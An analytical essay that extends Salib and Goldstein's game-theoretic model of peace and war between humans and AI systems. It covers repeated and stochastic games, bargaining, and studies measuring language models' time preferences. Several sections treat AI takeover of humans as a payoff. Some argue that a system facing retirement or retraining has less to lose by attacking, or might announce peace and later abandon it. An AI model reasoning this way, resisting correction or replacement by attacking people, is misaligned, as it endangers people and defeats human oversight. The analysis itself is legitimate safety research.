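### Folk theorems and moves that nobody can undo

The folk theorem seems to imply that patience can solve problems like this one. It got its name because game theorists knew the basic result in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. The published versions differ in how much cooperation they show is possible and under what conditions.

*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) shows that sufficiently patient players in an endlessly repeated game can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them more than a Nash equilibrium of the single round. They use a form of grim trigger, in which everyone plays the one-round equilibrium forever once someone deviates. Honest trade without courts is one example, and it needs a δ of 0.5.

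Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the result to a wider range of outcomes. They proved that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than their minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other can force on a player who responds as well as possible. If either player deviates, each limits the other to at most the minimax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the original plan. A deviation during the punishment restarts it.

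With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin also require the feasible payoffs to vary in as many independent directions as there are players. The group can then reward each member separately for helping to punish a deviator. In their example, three players always receive identical payoffs, so separate rewards are impossible. Each player's minimax payoff is 0, but no equilibrium has an average payoff below one-quarter for any δ below 1.

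Fudenberg and Maskin also found that discounting weakens threats, much as it limits the value of trade. In one of their examples, carrying out a punishment hurts the punisher more than the victim. The punisher will go through with it only under threat of a longer punishment, and enforcing that one requires a still stronger threat. Without discounting, each punishment can be longer than the last. With discounting, "arbitrarily long punishments are not arbitrarily severe," because distant rounds count for little, and eventually no punishment is severe enough to enforce the one before it. Fudenberg and Maskin avoid the problem by having both players punish each other for a fixed time.

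All these proofs assume that the other players can punish a deviation in later rounds, but a successful attacker loses only the remaining trade. Players in an ordinary repeated game may be able to deter a deviation by threatening a harsher punishment, but Salib and Goldstein's game has none, so deterrence depends entirely on the size of V.

Enough patience can still make trade better than attack here, because V grows without limit as δ approaches 1, while the prize stays at 5,000. The result would be different if a takeover kept benefiting the attacker forever.

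Game theorists study such situations as stochastic games, in which payoffs depend on a state that the players' moves can change. Salib and Goldstein's game begins in a state where both sides can trade. An attack moves it to a state where one side has won or both have suffered heavy losses. This state is absorbing, meaning that play never leaves it. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, point out that any one-shot game can be the first round of a stochastic game that then enters an absorbing state. Adding future rounds to the model therefore doesn't guarantee that trade beats attack if the first move can make those rounds irrelevant.

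Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved that a version of the folk theorem holds for many games of this kind. Renault and Ziliotto (2014), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, list the conditions:

- The average payoffs that players can reach in the long run must be the same whatever state the game starts in.
- Those payoffs must vary in as many independent directions as there are players.
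- The long-run minimax payoffs must also be the same whatever state the game starts in.

The attack game violates the condition on reachable payoffs. While both sides survive, each can average 3 per round. Once the AIs have won, humans can never get 3 per round again, whatever anyone does. Fudenberg and Yamamoto's theorem does not apply for a similar reason. It requires that no single player be able to prevent the game from reaching any of its states, and a successful attacker permanently prevents the game from returning to the trading state.

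These conditions are enough to guarantee a folk theorem, but cooperation can survive without them. For example, mutual trade remains an equilibrium in Salib and Goldstein's game when δ is at least 0.9994. Without the conditions, though, there is no general guarantee that enough patience will make cooperation possible.

Renault and Ziliotto give an example in which slightly more patience can destroy cooperation. Two players can share a total of 1 per round, but only if the first takes all of it for N rounds and the second takes all of it from then on. Each player can secure half by leaving early, so neither will stay for less than half. The two shares must therefore have the same present value, which requires δᴺ = 1/2. This is possible when δ is 0.5, about 0.707, about 0.794 and so on, but not at any value in between. The second player can get up to 1/2 when δ has one of these values, but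 at every other value, however close to 1, the first player leaves at the start and the second gets nothing. Salib and Goldstein's game has a single threshold because trade brings both sides the same gain in every round.

### How much trust peace requires

Two players who are patient enough to prefer trade may still attack each other. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium no matter how large V is, because a player whose opponent attacks immediately never receives any of V.

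The choice then depends on what each side expects of the other. Suppose a player believes that its opponent will trade with probability p and otherwise attack. Trading is worth pV. Attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), or 1,000 + 4,000p. Trading is at least as good if

p ≥ 1,000/(V − 4,000),

provided that V is at least 5,000. When V is exactly 5,000, the player must be certain that its opponent will trade. When V is 5,500, a probability of two-thirds is enough, and when V is 10,000, one-sixth is enough. For a daily trader with a 5 percent discount rate, whose V is about 22,400, trade is the better choice even if the chance that the opponent will trade is only about 5.4 percent.

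Salib and Goldstein use two ideas from game theory to argue that rational players would choose trade. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player gets more from it than from the other equilibrium. In a symmetrical game like this one, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its strategy is the better choice for a player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to make either move. Salib and Goldstein argue that cooperation meets both tests because players gain far more from it than from conflict.

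Cooperation is payoff-dominant, since V is well above the 1,000 from mutual attack. But it is risk-dominant only if V is more than 6,000, and the matrix specifies only that V is more than 5,000. Exceeding 6,000 takes a δ above 0.9995, or more than 2,000 rounds without discounting. If V is between 5,000 and 6,000, both sides would prefer mutual trade, but a player with no idea what the other will do should attack.

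With the payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's appendix, cooperating and attacking are equally good for a player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to do either. Cooperating is worth 12 over three rounds if the opponent also cooperates and nothing if it attacks, so the player expects 6. Attacking is worth 10 if the opponent cooperates and 2 if it also attacks, so the player again expects 6. The two equilibria therefore tie on risk dominance, although Salib and Goldstein describe cooperation as the only risk-dominant one. It would be the only one with a fourth round of trade.

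Salib and Goldstein accept that law becomes more useful when the payoffs from cooperation and conflict are closer together, or when the players doubt each other's payoffs or rationality. If V is 5,500, a grant of rights that raised AIs' confidence in humans from 50 to 70 percent would move them past the belief threshold, and they would trade instead of attacking. If V is 22,400, AIs with 50 percent confidence would choose trade even without the grant.

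Each side is also unsure how patient the other is. Humans might be patient enough to prefer peace but suspect that an AI system has a δ below 0.9994. If they are right, attacking is the AI's best choice whatever humans do, and humans should attack first. The probability p therefore cannot exceed the chance that the opponent is patient enough to want peace.

These thresholds also assume that the players settle the question of trust once. If an opponent that trades today will trade forever, the daily trader can accept a 94 percent chance of being wrong about the opponent. If the opponent might instead attack on any given day, that risk reduces V, as an ending risk does. The same trader can then tolerate only about a 0.05 percent chance of attack per day, or about 16 percent per year.

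## Does more patience always favour peace?

Patience favours peace in Salib and Goldstein's model only because the gain from attacking is fixed. But a side that permanently disempowers the other might keep benefiting for as long as trade would have lasted. Greater patience would then raise the value of victory as well as the value of trade, and could make attacking the better choice.

### A prize that pays every round

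Suppose that an attack costs c once and succeeds with probability p. A successful attacker receives w in every round from then on, while a failed attacker gets nothing more. Trade brings g in every round. Trade is then worth g/(1 − δ) and an attack is worth pw/(1 − δ) − c, so trade is at least as good if

g/(1 − δ) ≥ pw/(1 − δ) − c.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

g + (1 − δ)c ≥ pw.

The term (1 − δ)c is the cost of the attack spread evenly over all future rounds. A single cost of 100 is equivalent to a loss of 10 per round when δ is 0.9, but only 0.1 per round when δ is 0.999. As δ approaches 1, this term approaches zero, and a very patient player compares only the income from trade, g, with the expected income from conquest, pw.

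If g = 3, w = 5, p = 0.8 and c = 100, the expected income from conquest is 4 per round. Peace then requires 3 + 100(1 − δ) to be at least 4, which holds only if δ is 0.99 or less.

| δ | Value of trade | Value of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | −60 |
| 0.98 | 150 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.995 | 600 | 700 |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | 3,900 |

Impatient players keep the peace here because the losses from war come before the benefits. If a round lasts a month, a δ of 0.99 corresponds to a discount rate of about 13 percent a year, and a player who discounts at 5 percent a year would attack.

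This also affects which deterrents work. Raising the one-off cost of an attack from 100 to 1,100 moves the cut-off only from 0.99 to about 0.9991, so a patient enough player still attacks. Cutting the chance of success below 0.6 deters every player, however patient, because conquest then brings in less than 3 per round on average. Reducing what the winner can earn has the same effect. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans might build a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources valuable to AIs if they took over. To deter a patient AI, such a system would have to do lasting damage to production, because a loss the AI could soon recover would matter little to it.

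### A stock of resources or control of production

The fixed prize and the endless income are special cases of one model, in which an attack has a one-off effect and also changes the attacker's income in every later round. The one-off effect is a gain if the attacker seizes more than it spends on the attack, and a loss otherwise.

| | Trade brings the higher income (g > pw) | Attack brings the higher income (pw > g) |
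|---|---|---|
| **One-off gain from attack** | Patience favors peace | Attack is better at any δ |
| **One-off loss from attack** | Peace is better at any δ | Patience favors attack |

Salib and Goldstein's game belongs in the top left cell, with a one-off gain of 5,000 and no later income from victory. They describe an attacker as grabbing "a share of the limited value that exists today." That description fits resources that a winner would use up, such as stored fuel or computer chips it could not replace. It also fits an AI system with a limited goal, which might want a certain amount of computing time and nothing afterwards.

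An attacker that captured power plants, mines and chip factories would control everything they later produced. The endless income models that case better, and it seems closer to what Salib and Goldstein mean by permanent disempowerment. It may also fit a human attack. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement with an 80 percent overlap. An owner who switched to the replacement would benefit for as long as it ran.

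If the prize of 5,000 is justified as the present value of all that later production, it should rise with δ. Any test of what happens as players become more patient would then have to raise the prize along with the value of trade.

### What trade creates and conquest destroys

A good reply from Salib and Goldstein is that trade creates wealth that a conqueror would lose. In their original matrix, the two sides get at most 6,000 in total, but in the game with contracts they get more than 10,000. They argue that exchanges of labor can keep creating value even after every existing resource has reached its best user. If so, g could be larger than pw, in which case no amount of patience would make attack worthwhile.

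A very patient attacker prefers peace if s ≥ pk, where s is the attacker's share of total income under peace and k is the fraction of that total that survives a conquest. In the example above, each side gets half of a total of 6, and 5 survives. With p at 0.8, pk is about 0.67, so the attacker does better by attacking. Conquest would have to destroy at least 37.5 percent of total income to make peace the better choice.

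Both sides have to prefer peace. If p₁ and p₂ are their chances of winning when they attack first, some division of the income satisfies two very patient players only if

(p₁ + p₂)k ≤ 1.

If striking first gives no advantage, the two sides' chances of winning add up to 1, and any destruction leaves room for a peaceful division. This is true of Salib and Goldstein's imagined war, which has even odds and destroys 20 percent of resources, so an even split would keep the peace at any level of patience. The difficulty comes from the attacker's advantage in their main model.

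*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft essay on an online forum, extends Salib and Goldstein's matrix to economies in which humans and AIs already depend on each other. With moderate dependence, peace gives each side 3,500 and an AI that attacks peaceful humans gets 4,000. With deep dependence, where the AI needs people to maintain and expand its data centers, peace gives each side 4,000 and an AI that attacks peaceful humans gets 3,000. These numbers are illustrative payoffs from a single round. If they were yearly incomes instead, a very patient AI in the moderate case would attack if its chance of success was above 87.5 percent. In the deep case, it would never attack peaceful humans, even if it was certain to win.

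Research on war between states gives this reply some support. In a model by Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2022), greater gains from trade can reduce arming and calm international tensions. Whether they do depends on how destructive war is, how the players value the future, and how resources are divided at the start. Small gains may also be enough for peace, but only if resources are divided more unevenly at the start.

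For a patient attacker, the size of the gains from trade matters less than whether it could obtain the same benefits without the other side. AIs that could do all human work themselves would lose little by conquering people, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail if people had nothing left to sell.

### Models in which a longer future leads to war

Economists who study conflict have found that patience can work against peace. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) model rivals who compete over several periods and show that waste from conflict can increase with the value the rivals place on the future. It also increases with how much resources can grow, how much each side starts with, and how effective fighting is.

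Growth has a similar effect in the simple model above. If the incomes from trade and from conquest both grow by a fraction γ per round, then δ(1 + γ) replaces δ in the condition for peace. A player with a δ of 0.985 keeps the peace when there is no growth, but with growth of 1 percent per round it behaves like a player with a δ of about 0.995 and attacks. Growth helps peace if it raises the gains from trade faster than a conqueror's expected income, which might happen if humans and AIs kept finding new ways to be useful to each other.

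Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argue that rational rivals may fight even when they understand each other perfectly. Both could avoid the losses of war by dividing what is available today. But if a side that does better today will also do better tomorrow, the gains from winning grow over time, and settling means giving up the chance of a permanent advantage.

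*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) shows the mechanism most simply. It models two rivals who cannot make binding agreements to disarm. As long as both survive, they must pay for arms in every round, even while at peace. A war destroys some value, but it eliminates the loser, so the winner needs no arms afterwards.

Let D be the value that war destroys and E the combined cost of arms per round. War costs the two sides D now and saves them E in every later round, which is worth δE/(1 − δ) today. War therefore leaves more to share, on average, if

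δ > D/(D + E).

Above this cut-off, no side payment can buy peace, because the rivals value the gamble of war more than anything they could divide under peace.

McBride and Skaperdas tested the prediction on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Two players competed for 100 points in each round, and each paid a fee of 30 that stood for arms. Each could choose to split the points or to "flip." If both split, each kept 20 points after the fee in every round. If either flipped, 30 points were lost and the computer picked a winner at random. The winner made 40 points in that round and 100 in every later round, while the loser lost 30 points and then got nothing. The players chose once per match, and their choice applied to all its rounds.

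The experimenters varied the chance that the match would continue after each round. With these numbers, the cut-off is 30/(30 + 60), or one-third.

| Chance of another round | Expected points if both split | Expected points if either flips | Choices to flip | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Players were far more willing to fight when the match might continue. Increasing the chance of another round from 0.5 to 0.75 raised flipping only slightly, and the rise was not statistically significant across all sessions. This fits the theory, because both values are above the cut-off. About 54 percent of the students strictly followed the predicted pattern, flipping more often at both 0.5 and 0.75 than at zero.

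The same continuation chances produce the opposite result in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) found that a longer expected future significantly reduced opportunistic behavior. Players in that game survive being cheated and can respond in the next round.

Peace in this experiment creates nothing, so the students' behavior can't be applied directly to humans and AIs. Suppose peaceful trade added G to the two sides' joint income in each round, and war ended that gain. If G were at least as large as E, war would never be profitable, whatever the value of δ. In the experiment, trade worth 60 points per round to the pair would have been enough. But the model does include a cost that Salib and Goldstein leave out. Humans and AIs who traded without trusting each other might have to keep spending on defenses and surveillance, which would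 reduce g for each side.

The result also depends on whether better-armed rivals do more damage to each other in war. Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Costs of Conflict*, point out that models of this kind usually assume that destruction is fixed, however heavily the rivals arm. Cooperation is more likely if the damage increases as they arm.

Patience would raise the value of victory while there are no courts or other institutions to enforce agreements on arms, but McBride and Skaperdas expect it would also give people more reason to invest in building them. They therefore do not conclude that patience is always dangerous.

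### Holding out for better terms

Two sides that prefer trade to war still have to agree on terms. Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that a long shadow of the future makes an agreement easier to enforce but can make it harder to reach.

Fearon's model has two stages. Two states first choose between two deals, each favouring a different state. Each side waits for the other to give in, and both are worse off until one does. Once they have a deal, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and enforce the deal by grim trigger. Greater patience widens the range of deals that they can enforce in the second stage. In the first stage, it raises the lifetime value of the better deal, and it reduces how much each side loses by waiting, because an agreement next year is worth nearly as much as one today.

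Let r be the yearly discount rate, d the difference between the two deals, and C the two sides' combined yearly cost of having no agreement, measured on a scale where full cooperation brings them 1 a year. If neither side gives in at once, the expected delay in years is

d/[r(1 + C − d)].

With d = 1 and C = 10, the delay averages one year at a discount rate of 10 percent and ten years at 1 percent, and it grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. States also reach agreement faster if the gains from cooperating will last only a short time, because less is at stake.

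This bargaining could use up much of the value of trade. During the standoff, each side is indifferent between giving in and waiting longer, so its expected payoff is no better than if it accepted the worse deal immediately. Suppose humans and AIs had to choose between dividing 6 per round as 5 and 1 or as 1 and 5. Each side entering the standoff could expect only 1 per round. Against a fixed prize of 5,000, it would then need a δ of 0.9998 instead of 0.9994.

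Fearon finds some support in studies of real negotiations, where disputes about who should concede often appear to be a greater obstacle than fear of cheating. As Fearon notes, this evidence is biased because states that expect cheating may never start serious talks, so studies of negotiations will miss them.

The assumption that only two deals are possible matters a lot. If the sides can propose any compromise and know each other's position, bargaining models usually predict immediate agreement. When each side is unsure what the other would accept, some models still predict long delays, because a side can hold out to show that it can bear the delay.

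Enforceable contracts do not settle who gets the better terms. In a market with many buyers and sellers, competition would limit the gains from holding out, and neither side would lose much if a negotiation over one small job failed. But humans and AIs might also disagree over rules for the whole market, such as how heavily governments should tax AIs' earnings or how much computing power AIs could own. These rules would affect every later exchange, so two patient sides would have good reason to hold out over them.

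### When one side is more patient

Two sides that differ in patience can gain by trading early payoffs for late ones. Lehrer and Pauzner showed in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (1999) that this usually makes more outcomes possible than when players are equally patient.

Suppose two sides share 6 per round, and one has a δ of 0.9 and the other 0.99. An even split is worth 30 to the impatient side and 300 to the patient side. If the impatient side instead takes everything for the first ten rounds and the patient side takes everything afterwards, both are better off, with about 39 for the impatient side and 543 for the patient side. Fujishige and Chen (2013) proved that a longer horizon generally widens the range of such trades.

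By round eleven, the impatient side has received all its payments, so it no longer has a reason to keep the peace. Lehrer and Pauzner found that players cannot sustain many of these plans in equilibrium, however patient they are, even when both would do better under the whole plan than on their own. Under the folk theorem, equally patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that leave both better off than on their own, provided they are patient enough.

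An agreement prevents war only if it leaves both sides with enough to gain in every round. The less patient side needs the larger share if winning a war would bring a fixed sum. If winning would bring an endless income, the more patient side needs it, because the one-off losses of war deter that side less.

In the earlier example, with w = 5, p = 0.8 and c = 100, suppose one side has a δ of 0.98 and the other 0.995. Peace requires each side to receive at least 4 − 100(1 − δ) per round, which is 2 for the less patient side and 3.5 for the more patient one. Splitting the 6 per round evenly would fail, because the more patient side would get only 3 and would do better to attack. Giving it between 3.5 and 4 satisfies both. The two sides can share the remaining 0.5 per round differently over time, so the less patient side could take it in the early rounds and the more patient side later.

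A peaceful division exists in this example only if the two values of 1 − δ add up to at least 0.02. With the fixed prize of 5,000, one existed only if they added up to no more than 0.0012. If both sides in the current example had a δ of 0.995, each would need 3.5 out of a total of 6, so no division would keep the peace.

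## How patient are AI systems, and how patient are people toward them?

Whether any division of the gains can maintain peace depends on how patient both sides are. An AI system's effective patience combines how heavily its goals weigh later outcomes, how long it expects to exist with those goals, and how long it expects humans to keep trading.

Let δ stand for only the first of these. Let h₁ be the chance, in each round, that someone deletes the system or changes its goals, and h₂ the chance that humans stop trading. The next round's gain is worth δ(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) of its face value. When 1 − δ, h₁ and h₂ are small, the total discount per round is about their sum. For trade to be worth more than Salib and Goldstein's fixed prize of 5,000, this sum can be at most about 0.0006 per round. With one trade a day, that is about 22 percentage points a year.

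This limit is easy to exceed. If a system discounts at 5 percent a year, the two risks can add only about 17 percentage points before the total reaches the limit. If the system expects its developer to replace it after two years on average, h₁ alone adds 50 points, and trade is worth only about 2,000. The risk of replacement lowers the value of trade but not the value of a successful attack, because such an attack would remove the people who could replace the system. A system that expects to be retired soon therefore has less to lose by fighting.

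### Where an AI system's time preference comes from

An AI system whose only goal is to finish today's task gives no weight to trade next year, though it also has little use for a prize it could spend only next year. A system whose goal is to produce as much of something as possible, no matter when, has a δ of 1. A highly capable system could have either kind of goal.

The discount factor that developers use in training does not necessarily show how patient the finished system is. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behavior, developers often multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. This looks just like δ, but γ is a setting of the training procedure that controls how much credit an early action receives for a later reward.

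One difference is that time in training is measured in steps, and a step may last a second or less. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and one step per second, a reward due tomorrow would be worth about 10⁻³⁷⁷ times as much as the same reward now. A system that had adopted this as its own time preference would be practically indifferent to tomorrow. If γ is 1, a reward counts the same however many steps pass before it arrives. But training usually consists of separate episodes, such as one answer or one task, and rewards nothing that happens after an episode ends. During training, a goal that concerns only the current task can lead to the same behavior, and so earn the same rewards, as a goal that concerns the next century.

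Language models also learn from human writing, which is full of attitudes to waiting, and users can instruct them to be more or less patient. It may also be possible to adjust a model's patience by altering its internal activity. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that doing this to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, raised the odds that it would favor a long-term answer over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. Stronger adjustments made its writing worse.

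Developers might use such methods to make AI systems patient enough for peace. But Salib and Goldstein count retraining an AI to have different goals as an attack on it, and changing its time preference could count as such retraining. Developers would do better to do this before a system can resist.

### Who is the long-run player?

The value of continued trade to a player depends on how long that player will last. When a person talks to a language model, the player on the AI side could be the conversation, the running copy of the model, the model version, or a line of successors with the same goals. Their lifetimes can differ greatly. The table assumes daily trade, a perfectly patient player and a purely illustrative average lifetime for each.

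| Player | What ends it | Assumed average life | Value of trade (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The user stops writing | 1 day | 3 |
| Running copy | The operator shuts it down | 30 days | 90 |
| Model version | The developer retires it | 2 years | 2,190 |
| Line of successors | A successor has different goals | 20 years | 21,900 |

Only the line of successors reaches 5,000, which requires an average life of about 4.6 years. In the table, each shorter-lived player receives the full gain of 3 per day, but a single copy among thousands would probably receive much less.

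How much an AI system values future trade depends on whose gains count toward its goals. A copy that cares only about its own activity gets nothing from trade that happens after its operator shuts it down, but a copy that wants some change in the world can count the income other copies earn after that, as long as they work toward the same change. Salib and Goldstein rely on this when they treat millions of copies as one agent. The same reasoning could extend to later model versions, but developers train new versions partly to correct the behavior of old ones, so a system cannot assume that its successors will share its goals.

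Models may also differ in how much they would mind such a change. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, some of which described a future in which the model's own preferences had reversed. Larger models were less willing to accept large reversals. The researchers stress that this does not show that present-day models actively resist changes to their values. But if more capable systems do object more strongly, the prospect of retraining will be a stronger reason not to trade.

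In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Goldstein, Salib and legal scholar Yonathan Arbel ask how the law could tell one AI from another when AIs can copy themselves, split and merge. They distinguish two tasks: linking each AI's actions to a responsible human, and sorting AIs into lasting units with stable goals. They propose an "algorithmic corporation," a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property and make contracts in its own name, and the AIs running it would have reason to share control only with systems that had similar goals.

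Such a corporation could outlast any model version, just as companies outlast their managers. Its property would give today's AIs a stake in trade that continued after they were retired. The ending risk h₁ would then be the chance that control passed to systems with different goals.

Companies retire commercial model versions quickly. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for language models, included Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in experiments between December 2024 and March 2025. A follow-up test in January 2026 could not include it because Google had already retired it.

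A developer can run a retired model again if it has kept the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

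Storing a model's weights makes it possible to run the model again after a shutdown. A stored model earns nothing, so a promise to keep its weights raises the value of future trade (V) only if the model expects someone to run it again, or expects to own property when that happens. If it is certain to restart after ten years and discounts at 5 percent a year, trade after the restart is worth about 61 percent of what it would be worth without the pause. For a perfectly patient model, a pause of any length would not reduce this value, as long as the full stream of trade still lay ahead.

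### What models choose between money now and money later

Researchers usually measure time preference by offering a choice between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. *Utility Engineering* had models choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, it estimated the later payment that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that payment was $2,000, for example, the model valued a dollar after that delay at 50 cents today.

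They then compared two ways of describing how value falls with delay. Under exponential discounting, which the formula for V assumes, a payoff loses the same fraction of its value in each period. Under hyperbolic discounting, a payment x after d days is worth

x/(1 + kd),

where a larger k means less patience. Value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The hyperbolic curve closely matched the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the exponential curve did not. Across models, the hyperbolic curve fitted better as models became more capable. The main analysis left out models whose choices did not produce a consistent curve, so it describes only the more orderly ones. The discussion of the experiment gives no rates that would allow a conversion into δ.

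The researchers also found that the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were highly stable when the questions changed in language, punctuation, phrasing or option labels. But these tests covered general preferences between outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or reducing world poverty, and did not repeat the experiment on delayed payments.

*EconEvals* asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. It repeated each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the repetitions, and then found the annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices.

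GPT-5 had an annual rate of 4.9 percent. Dividing by 365 gives a loss of about 0.000134 per day, or a δ of 0.99987 for a daily round. The next table shows what this and several other rates imply for trade worth 3 per round, if nothing else could end the trade.

| Model | Annual rate | δ per day | V, daily trade | V, weekly trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.99990 | 28,800 | 4,100 |
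| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.99987 | 22,300 | 3,200 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.99985 | 20,700 | 3,000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.99969 | 9,700 | 1,400 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.99969 | 9,600 | 1,400 |

GPT-5 mini had the lowest rate of the 16 models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest. All 16 would therefore be patient enough for peace with daily trade, but none would be with weekly trade. The volume of trade matters more here than the differences in patience between models.

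A model's discount rate could also depend on the length of the delay. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's choices implied a rate of 24.8 percent a year when the delay was one month but only 9 percent when it was five years. With daily trade, the first rate gives a V of about 4,400, which falls short of the threshold, and the second gives about 12,200, which clears it easily.

Adding a user's name to the question had no significant effect on the rates in a test of 36 names on six models, while the choice of model explained nearly 98 percent of the variation. A name is a small change in wording, though, and larger changes have had larger effects.

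These rates also probably don't measure a model's own patience. The models were choosing on a user's behalf, and annual rates of 4 to 11 percent would be fairly ordinary financial advice. When told which interest rate the user preferred, most models applied it almost perfectly. An AI agent trading for someone might likewise adopt that person's patience. Salib and Goldstein's argument concerns systems that pursue their own goals, whose rates could be quite different.

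Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave models a standard questionnaire about payments delayed by up to about six months. They report a discount rate (k) of about 0.0016 per day for Claude and Gemini models, compared with 0.013 for people, which makes the models about eight times as patient on this test.

The answers of smaller models were often incoherent when examined closely. Qwen3-4B, when told to reason step by step, chose $31 immediately over $620 in a week, citing inflation as a reason not to wait. In another trial, it chose $47 immediately over $924 after 160 days. It switched to waiting when the later amount was $925, even though it gave almost the same reasons for taking the money at once.

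In a separate test, the researchers offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and varied the order of the options. With no deadline stated, Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the later payment when the earlier one was listed first, but only 23 percent of the time when the later one was listed first. The preferences of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were much more stable. Across the two orders, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later payment 96 and 92 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 chose it 92 and 83 percent of the time.

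Even a stable preference in this test is weak evidence about patience. The smallest later payment was $100,000, five times the early one, so anyone who discounts at less than about 18 percent a year should wait for it. Keeping the peace with weekly trade requires a rate of at most 3.2 percent, so the test cannot distinguish a player that would keep the peace from one that would attack.

By contrast, the earlier *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted the future more steeply than people did, over delays of one month to 50 years. Newer models may be more patient, but the studies also used different questions and sums of money. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that the choices of most models, including several that reason before answering, still did not follow a regular pattern of discounting.

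Some answers may imitate people's. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model asked to explain its choices replied that it had no preference of its own and had estimated a discount rate that people commonly show in such experiments. This is weak evidence, because models do not always describe their own workings accurately. Still, imitation could explain why a system with no need to spend money would discount future money as people do.

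### When patience changes with distance

A single δ does not describe AI systems or people well if they discount hyperbolically. With a k of 0.0016, a payoff tomorrow is worth 0.9984 of the same payoff today, which is below the required 0.9994. A player who applied a δ of 0.9984 to every later day would value endless daily trade at only about 1,900. But under the hyperbolic curve, each further day of delay reduces a payoff's value by a smaller proportion than the day before. The daily δ rises above 0.9994 at a delay of about three years, and the total value of endless trade is infinite.

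This makes less difference in practice than one might expect. For a player with a k of 0.0016, daily trade is worth 5,000 only if it lasts at least 23 years. With the human k of 0.013, it would have to last more than 500 million years. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the delays of a few months on which the curve is based, so they illustrate the mathematics and do not predict behavior.

Hyperbolic discounting also makes players change their minds as a choice comes closer. With a k of 0.013, a person prefers $50 today to $60 in 30 days, because the later payment is worth only about $43 to them now. If both payments are moved a year further away, the same person prefers to wait for the $60. This is present bias, an extra preference for whatever is available immediately.

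Present bias could undermine a plan for peace. Suppose an AI system has a k of 0.0016, trades daily, and faces a 0.0003 chance each day, or about 10 percent a year, that trade will end. If it could attack today for a prize of 5,000, it would, because it values continued trade at only about 2,900. If it decides today whether to attack in five years, it prefers peace, because trade from that date is worth about 5,400 to it, measured against a prize of 5,000 on the same date. But when the date arrives, it will again value continued trade at only about 2,900 and will prefer to attack.

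A system like this could sincerely announce a peaceful plan and later abandon it without any change in its goals or circumstances. Humans who looked only at its long-range plans would overestimate how safe it was. If the system recognized the problem, it might welcome a way to bind itself, but a court could not provide one.

### How AI systems play repeated games

While questions about money test how a model values delay, repeated games test whether it responds to the chance that dealings will continue. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) held repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments among language models and ten simple programs with fixed strategies. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the goods game without courts. Before each move, the researchers told the models the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that it would end after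 that round. They also told the models to maximize their total score.

The table shows how often Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Average length | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 10 rounds | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 4 rounds | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 1.3 rounds | 2% | 96% |

With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 0.5. That chance was 0.9 and 0.75 in the first two conditions and 0.25 in the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much as the theory predicts, but GPT-4o mini became more cooperative in the third condition, where the chance was too low for grim trigger to sustain cooperation.

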